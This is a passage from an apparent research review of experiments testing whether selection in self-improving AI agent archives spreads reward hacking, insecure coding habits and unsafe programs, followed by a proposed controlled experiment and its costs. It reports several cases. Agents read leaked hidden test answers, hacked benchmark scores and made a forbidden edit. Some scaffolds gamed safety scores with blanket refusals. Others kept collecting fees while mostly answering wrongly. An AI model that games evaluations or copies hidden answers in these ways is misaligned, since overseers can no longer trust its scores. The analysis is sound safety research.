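Selection for capability alone did not make scaffolds less safe. Two of the three winners had safety scores within the range of the starting scaffolds, and the third scored slightly above it. Rosser and Foerster conclude that ignoring safety creates no strong pressure in either direction. They also tested three scaffolds from the original ADAS work, which had also selected only for capability. These scored 57.0, 76.4 and 61.0 on safety, all higher than the starting scaffolds.

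This is the opposite of the AFlow result, but the two experiments measured different things. A coding workflow that answers a malware request with code has failed. But a scaffold designed for multiple-choice questions might answer a harmful request with a single letter, which is safe only because it is useless. A helpfulness test would show whether this happened, but the paper reports none for the scaffolds selected for capability alone.

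When selection rewarded safety, the three best overall scaffolds scored an average of 79.4 percent higher on safety than the safest starting one. The paper's claim that capability held up or improved is less convincing. The winner on DROP scored 62.0, near the bottom of the starting range of 61.4 to 78.0. The largest capability gain, 21 percent on GPQA, came from a scaffold other than the one in the table, and it scored only 57.6 on a helpfulness test where the starting scaffolds scored at least 85.

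The safety score could also be gamed. The safest scaffold in the GPQA run scored 95.2 for safety but only 49.6 for helpfulness. Rosser and Foerster found that some scaffolds gave a stock apology to any question outside their subject, and they excluded these when choosing the best overall.

Selection may not fully explain the safer scaffolds either, because the safety mode also changed the instructions for writing them. When Claude produced a new scaffold from a single parent, it received an instruction drawn at random from a list of 18 aimed at capability, to which the safety mode added seven aimed at safety. One of the seven was to add a mechanism that returns a default output when it detects harmful behaviour. Edits like that would raise the safety score even if the system picked parents at random, and a scaffold could game the score by returning the default output too readily. In the terms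 of the Price equation, the experiment changed both selection and transmission at once.

The harm mode avoids this problem because it used the same editing instructions as the capability mode, but its effect was small. The most harmful evolved scaffold scored 81.6 for harm and the most harmful starting scaffold scored 76.8, each with a margin of error of 4.8 points. The most capable scaffold from the same run was safer than all seven starting ones. Rosser and Foerster's conclusion that unsafe scaffolds are easier to find doesn't follow from these numbers.

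The safety measurements may also be less reliable than the differences between scores suggest. One starting scaffold, Role Assignment, scored 18.0 for safety in one set of results and 53.6 in another. This 35.6-point gap is larger than most of the differences the experiment was designed to measure. Comparing the average safety of all scaffolds in each generation, over several runs per mode, would be much more informative than comparing winners.

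### An insecure habit that outlasts its reward

A trait can survive after selection stops favouring it. Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, studied whether coding agents could acquire an insecure programming habit during evolution and pass it to later versions. They evolved the Darwin Gödel Machine, SICA and Hyperagents on either clean task sets or contaminated ones that favoured the habit. They then gave one evolved agent from each run ten neutral tasks, three times each, and checked whether its code showed the habit.

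| System | Contaminated runs | Runs with the habit | Clean runs | Runs with the habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, altered prompt | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| SICA | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Hyperagents | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

All 30 solutions in each of the seven affected runs had the habit. It never appeared in the eight clean runs, so it wasn't simply how these models write code.

The Darwin Gödel Machine developed the habit only after Roesner and Kohno changed the prompt used to propose improvements. In early tests, the original prompt, which asked for general improvements, produced no tools in which the habit could appear. The added security seems to have been a lucky side effect of a rule against overfitting. The researchers also used different models in different systems, so the prompt may not explain all of the difference between the systems.

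In one of the runs without the habit, the agent had written itself a tool with an insecure default but never used it on the neutral tasks. An audit of the code alone would have flagged this agent, although it behaved safely.

Because the contaminated tasks favoured the habit, the first stage of the experiment doesn't show what happens to a trait that the score ignores. The second stage does. The researchers took one affected agent from each system and continued its evolution on other tasks. These are the numbers of solutions, out of 30, that still had the habit:

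| Later tasks | Darwin Gödel Machine, altered prompt | SICA | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean tasks | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| A general security benchmark with one relevant task added | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| Tasks designed to remove this habit | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Clean evolution had almost no effect on the habit. An agent with the habit scored as well as one without it, so selection did not remove it. The editing models had no failed task to prompt them to change that part of the scaffold, so each offspring inherited it. The later evolution ran for only four to ten generations with one agent per system, so it can't show how long such a habit would persist.

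The specially designed tasks did much better, but they removed the insecure instructions completely only in Hyperagents. In SICA, the agent's solutions were safe, but a milder version of the instructions remained in the scaffold. Developers can't design such tasks unless they know which habit to look for.

SICA has three language-model reviewers examine each proposed change, but they did not stop the insecure instructions either. In one run, the model writing the edits identified the problem and proposed a safer version, but the insecure version remained because it was the one that passed the tests.

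Roesner and Kohno also found a leak that affects the Polyglot results in the previous section. In both the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents, the hidden tests and reference solutions remained in the version history of each task's files. During preliminary runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found and used them. The Hyperagents developers confirmed the fault. The published experiments used older models, which may never have looked there. But the leak covered held-out Polyglot tasks as well as those used for selection, so testing on the held-out tasks would not have revealed this kind of cheating.

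### When the recorded score is out of date

A score can also fail to reflect safety because the rules have changed since the system recorded it. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) evolved programs that must check whether a user has permission before acting. The first program checks every time. The editing model has to make it run more efficiently, and can do so by having it reuse the last answer until the version number of the user's access token changes. The resulting program passes every test and is more efficient, so selection favours it.

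The researchers then changed the service so that someone further up the chain could withdraw permission without changing that number. The more efficient program now acted without permission, while the original still behaved correctly. New tests exposed the failure, but the archive kept the old scores.

The experiment covered 48 such histories, using the parent-selection and archive code from the Darwin Gödel Machine and OpenEvolve. When the system chose programs by their old scores, it kept the same 22 unsafe programs up to iteration 100, even though each of their archives also contained a correct program. When it chose from the same archives by current test results, all 48 chosen programs passed those tests. Six of them still acted without permission on a separate set of tests, so the current tests had gaps too.

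This is the clearest evidence here that selection can preserve an unsafe trait. Both methods chose from identical archives, so the edits cannot explain why their results differed. The result is narrower than a loss of refusals, because the researchers deliberately introduced the change that made the programs unsafe. But an archive that scores each variant once, when it enters, has the same weakness.

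Whether unsafe programs appeared still depended on the editing model. All 22 came from GPT-5.6 Sol and none from Claude Sonnet 4.5. But in a separate experiment with an existing permission system, old scores preserved unsafe programs in 12 of 24 histories in which Claude wrote the edits.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues also tested how lineages recover. They took 42 programs that had failed and asked models either to repair the failed program or to start again from the original. Starting again restored safety more often, although the size of the advantage depended on the model. In an archive that keeps every variant, the original is still available as a parent, but a rule that favours high scores will seldom pick it.

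## What these systems lack as experiments on selection

An experiment on selection needs two sets of runs that differ only in how the system picks parents, and a count of gaming in each set. No archive study described so far meets both requirements. Some varied parent selection but measured only performance, while others looked for gaming under a single selection rule.

### Random parents, but no count of gaming

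Zhang and colleagues never picked parents at random in the Darwin Gödel Machine. One comparison kept the editing agent fixed, and another removed the archive, which eliminated both selection and the choice among lineages. *Meta-Reflective Evolution Effectively Improves Production AI Systems* (2026) compares four ways of choosing parents. In its other comparisons, it follows a useful rule for such cases and doesn't count a result as causal if two parts of the loop changed at once.

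In an appendix, Hyperagents (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues) reports five runs that picked parents at random throughout. The average test score on paper review and robotics rose from 0.030 to 0.428, compared with 0.532 under the usual rule, so random parents produced 79 percent of the usual gain. The researchers still selected the best agent at the end by its score, but most of the improvement didn't depend on favouring high scorers as parents.

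Nobody has reported how much gaming those runs contained. Wang and colleagues left baseline and comparison runs out of their audit. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say they released all their logs, so others could audit the runs. Using Luna, the auditing model, to check about 1,800 code changes in the benchmark cost $7.90. If the runs lasted 100 iterations each, auditing five with random parents and five with the usual rule would cost about $5.

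*ShinkaEvolve* (2025), another system for evolving programs, also compares selection rules. Favouring high-scoring programs worked better than both choosing at random and always building on the best one. The reported comparison concerns performance, but a count of hacks under each rule would also have been informative, because one of the tasks was circle packing, on which Vesper's agents later produced impossible scores.

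Without a count under random selection, the editing model's habits are easy to mistake for the effects of selection. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) studied those habits by having a language model make chains of 300 successive edits to a small program. They accepted every valid edit, so nothing was selected. In 87 percent of the chains, more than 93 percent of the edits returned to a program structure that had already appeared. A conventional method that replaces random pieces of code showed no comparable tendency.

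The programs were written in a tiny language for moving around a grid, so these percentages won't apply to Python scaffolds. But they show that similar code in many variants is weak evidence of selection. If ten lineages in an archive contain the same trick, the model may have written it independently in each one.

### Few runs, and few variants examined

The published results for the Darwin Gödel Machine come from three runs on Polyglot and, as far as the paper reports, one on SWE-bench. Hyperagents had five runs per method, and Vesper had two per condition. *Predict Before You Modify* (2026), a follow-up to Hyperagents, still has only five runs per condition, each lasting 40 generations.

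With so few runs, even large effects can go undetected. If two conditions with two runs each had the same effect on gaming, both runs under one condition would still contain more gaming than both runs under the other a third of the time. With five pairs of runs, the test used for Hyperagents can't give a two-sided p-value below 0.0625. The significant results in that paper presumably come from a one-sided test, which requires all five pairs to differ in the same direction. The lack of a significant difference between choosing parents at random and using the usual rule is therefore poor evidence that selection doesn't matter.

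Researchers also tend to examine the winners. The report on the marker-removal incident discusses two agents out of up to 150, and the AFlow safety test covered only the first workflow and the best one. Vesper's detector checked every candidate, but only in runs where it also stopped hacks from reproducing.

Suppose that eight of an archive's ten most prolific parents game their scores. If 24 of the other 30 variants do too, gaming is equally common in both groups, and its high rate among the prolific parents is not by itself evidence of selection. The selection term of the Price equation depends on this comparison, so calculating it requires data on the other variants as well as the prolific parents.

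### Short lineages

Because the archive branches, a run of 80 iterations produces lineages shorter than 80 generations. The Darwin Gödel Machine's two winning agents were six and four edits away from the first agent.

Random choice would give similar lengths. About 41 new agents joined the archive in the SWE-bench run. If each had come from a parent picked at random among those already there, the last would have been on average

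1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/41 = 4.3

edits from the start. This sum grows very slowly, and an average of ten edits would take more than 12,000 agents. Favouring recent high scorers makes lineages longer, but merely extending a run adds less depth than one might expect.

Four to six edits are enough for a trick to appear and be inherited, but they give selection little chance to refine it, for instance by turning a crude exploit into one that reviewers miss. Biologists study such gradual change over far longer periods. A bacterial experiment published in 1994 covered 10,000 generations, and *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) cites it as a precedent for its own experiment.

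### What an archive can't evolve

The language models in these archives are frozen, so selection can only favour code and prompts that bring out a disposition the model already has. An archive run therefore can't show whether selection would produce a model that deceives its trainers, the main concern of the 2023 model-organisms proposal.

Because the models are frozen, running the same scaffold on a different model is a simple test of where a trait comes from. Zhang and colleagues did this for performance. Their best SWE-bench agent evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but its scaffold also raised the score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 19.0 to 59.5 percent and that of o3-mini from 23.0 to 33.0 percent. A gaming trait that survived the same change would probably be in the scaffold, but if it disappeared, the first model's tendencies must have contributed.

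Agents in these archives compete only to become parents. They don't have to earn money or obtain computing time, and they can't gain by taking resources from others. These archives therefore can't test Hendrycks's prediction about competition.

### Editing models that read the scores

In all five systems compared earlier, the model that writes the edits is told to improve performance and is given earlier results. It can therefore do some of the selection itself, by keeping changes that raised the score and dropping those that didn't.

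Picking parents at random doesn't prevent this. A hyperagent's editing procedure has access to the whole archive, including the evaluations, so it can copy a successful trick from an agent that isn't its parent. In another five runs, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues started with random parent selection but let the agents rewrite the selection rule. In every run, the agents replaced random choice within a few iterations, using a formula that favours high scorers and gives a bonus to agents with few children.

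If gaming increases in such a system, there are three possible explanations. Selection may have spread it, the editing model may write gaming edits regardless of what the evaluator rewards, or the model may write them because the results it is given show that gaming raises scores. Hiding the results from the model rules out the third explanation.

### A market whose rules nobody knows

Pilgrim and colleagues hid both the results and the goal. Each run had 20 agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6, that differed only in their system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives with every task). In each of 25 rounds, all the agents received the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936).

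Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, so an agent had to be right 80 percent of the time to break even. In the token market, wrong answers cost nothing but each output token cost one unit, so an agent broke even at 100 tokens per answer.

The system removed agents with a negative balance. To replace each one, it picked one of the five most profitable agents at random and had Claude rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation". Neither the agents nor the model rewriting the prompts knew the payment rule or received any feedback, so they could not aim for a higher profit.

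Pilgrim and colleagues added a neutral condition without payments to measure the editing model's own bias, which an earlier study of cooperation among language-model agents could not rule out. In each round of this condition, two randomly chosen agents left, and rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents took their places. They ran each condition ten times, using the same ten sets of problems, and the table gives the averages.

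| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round | Founding lineages left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 | 5.1 of 20 |
| Token market | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 | 1.3 of 20 |
| Neutral | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 | 6.7 of 20 |

Accuracy collapsed in the token market although the market did not penalize accuracy. Claude solves these problems better when it writes out its working, which takes tokens. Selection for short answers therefore also selected for wrong ones, another case of pleiotropy. Prompts from the last rounds include "You are a silent calculator" and "Do not write a single word".

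Accuracy rose by 57 points in the accuracy market, but it also rose by 29 points in the neutral condition, which had no selection, apparently because the rewriting model tends to add advice about careful reasoning. In the token market, this bias worked against selection. Accuracy fell by only 27 points from its starting level but ended 57 points below the neutral condition, so the raw change shows less than half of selection's effect.

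These comparisons are approximate. The rise in the neutral condition was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The neutral runs also replaced two agents per round, compared with 0.74 in the accuracy market, so the rewriting model had more opportunities to shift the average. The rewriting model probably accounts for less than half of the improvement in the accuracy market. The token market replaced 1.99 agents per round, so comparing it with the neutral condition is much fairer.

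Pilgrim and colleagues hesitate to call the token market's result reward hacking, because nobody gave the agents a reward function to exploit. It still counts as evaluation gaming, since the agents collected a fee for answering problems they had mostly stopped solving, and selection spread the prompts that made them do so.

The experiment gains this clarity by giving up a good deal of realism. Only a system prompt evolves, on one model and one kind of problem, and real developers usually look at results before they edit an agent. The agents don't trade or communicate, and one agent's earnings don't reduce another's, so the market still lacks competition for a shared resource. The researchers also chose a task on which they already knew that shorter answers would be less accurate, whereas in an archive nobody has a list of the traits linked to the score.

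### Accidents and deliberate experiments

Accidental cases have an advantage because nobody planted the failure. The developers had even forbidden the edit that node 114 made. The setting was also realistic, since it used commercial models and a standard coding benchmark. Because the records are public, other people could investigate questions that the developers didn't. Wang and colleagues audited the logs for tampering, and Roesner and Kohno found leaked answers in the Polyglot tasks.

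Critics usually object that deliberate organisms are contrived. Vaid gave agents a test that no correct program could pass, and the token market charged agents for what made them accurate. Such results are a poor guide to how often a failure will happen elsewhere, but they can still identify a cause because the comparison runs share the same contrivance. The neutral agents solved the same artificial problems as the others, so the problems can't explain why only the token market's agents got worse.

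To check whether the same cause operates elsewhere, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with other tasks, models and kinds of variant.

One well-documented accident is enough to refute the claim that AI systems game their evaluators only when researchers set them up to do it. Accidents prove little about selection, however, because even a thousand incidents like node 114's would not show whether selection spreads gaming if nobody varied the selection rule.

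Researchers can use an accidental loophole in an experiment by leaving it in place and varying only how the system picks parents.

### A two-by-two experiment

The Polyglot leak, which left the answers in each task's version history, would suit this purpose. The Darwin Gödel Machine's code is public, so a researcher could run it under four conditions: with or without the leak, and with or without selection.

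In the exploitable version of the evaluator, the answers stay in the version history for 40 of the 60 tasks used to score agents. The researcher deletes the other 20 answers so that agents that cheat don't get perfect scores, which would bar them from becoming parents. In the hardened version, the researcher deletes all 60. An agent that honestly solves 14 percent of the tasks would score about 71 percent in the exploitable version by copying every available answer, which would multiply its weight in the selection formula by more than 30.

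With selection on, the published formula picks the parents. Picking them at random would remove selection, but it would also produce shorter lineages, with fewer edits in which gaming could accumulate. It is better to pair each run that uses selection with a control run. If the run with selection edits its 24th agent in round 50, the control run also edits its own 24th agent in round 50, whatever that agent scored. If that agent can't edit code, the control run uses the next one that can. The two family trees then have nearly the same shape, but in the control run an agent's score doesn't affect how many offspring it has.

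Gaming is measured after the runs by giving every working variant from all four conditions, including variants that evolved without the leak, the same 60 new tasks. The answers are left in the version history with an instruction not to consult them, and software outside the agent records how often each variant opens them anyway.

Everything else stays fixed, including the models and the results shown to the model that proposes edits. A pilot is needed to find a model that looks in the version history sometimes but not always, because selection can only act on behavior that varies. The models in the original experiments may never look there.

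The three explanations for gaming predict different results:

| Condition | Selection spreads gaming | The model writes gaming edits regardless | The model sees that gaming pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection on, answers leaked | High | Same as the others | High |
| Selection off, answers leaked | Low | Same as the others | High |
| Selection on, answers removed | Low | Same as the others | Low |
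| Selection off, answers removed | Low | Same as the others | Low |

The real result would probably be a mixture. Suppose that variants open the answers on 45, 20, 8 and 10 percent of tasks, in the order of the table. With the leak, selection adds 25 points. Without it, selection removes 2, perhaps because searching for answers that aren't there wastes time. The effect of selection rewarding the leak is the difference between these:

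(45 − 20) − (8 − 10) = 27 points

The 20 and 10 percent figures are both without selection, and the gap between them comes from the editing model's response to evidence that exploiting the leak raises scores. The remaining 10 percent reflects both the editing model's tendency to write edits that exploit the leak and the frozen model's tendency to look for answers under any scaffold. Testing the starting agent would separate these two tendencies.

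Hitchhiking could distort a single run, but its effect should average out over many runs. A researcher could test for it by removing the gaming edit from the most successful lineages. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues did something similar when they rebuilt evolved hyperagents without the edits to one of the agents' two parts.

### Why the run is the unit to count

Forty runs might produce 1,600 working variants, but these would not be independent observations because many share ancestors. In eight of the ten runs of the simulated token market, the final population descended from a single founder. Pilgrim and colleagues therefore used the run as their main unit of analysis, although they had data on 1,751 agents.

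A standard formula shows how much the shared ancestry matters. If a run has *m* variants and the correlation between variants in the same run is ρ, the run contains about as much information as

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent variants. With 41 variants and a correlation of 0.5, that is just under two. Analysing the variants as if they were independent would make chance differences between runs look highly significant.

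The number of runs therefore limits what the experiment can detect. Suppose that the rate of gaming varies between runs of the same condition with a standard deviation of 20 points. With ten runs per condition, the 27-point effect above would have a standard error of

20 × √(4/10) = 12.6 points

so it would be only a little more than twice its standard error. An experiment of this size would reliably detect effects of about 35 points. Detecting 20 points would take about 31 runs per condition, though the pairing of runs might reduce that number.

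### What it would cost

One run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Forty runs would cost about $880,000 and take about a year and a half if done one after another.

Polyglot is far cheaper. Zhang and colleagues estimate that testing an agent on 60 tasks with o3-mini costs $5, so scoring each agent and then measuring its gaming would cost $10. They don't price edits separately, but an edit is a coding task, and a SWE-bench task costs about $6, so $12 is a reasonable guess for diagnosing an agent and writing the edit. An 80-iteration run would then cost about $1,800, and forty runs about $70,000.

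Testing the agents on the first 60 tasks would account for about $16,600 of the $22,000 SWE-bench budget, leaving at most $67 per edit. At that price, forty Polyglot runs would cost about $250,000. A newer model could raise or lower the total.

Vesper would allow a cheaper pilot. Its runs with the larger model cost $391 each and took between 10 and 20 hours, so forty would cost under $16,000. GPT-5.2-codex already produces hacks on the circle-packing task, and checking each packing exactly would make the evaluator harder to exploit. Vesper's selection rule also has an option to choose parents uniformly at random, which Ishibashi and colleagues set to zero. However, each Vesper population holds at most five programs, so the researcher would also have to remove programs from full populations at random rather than by score.
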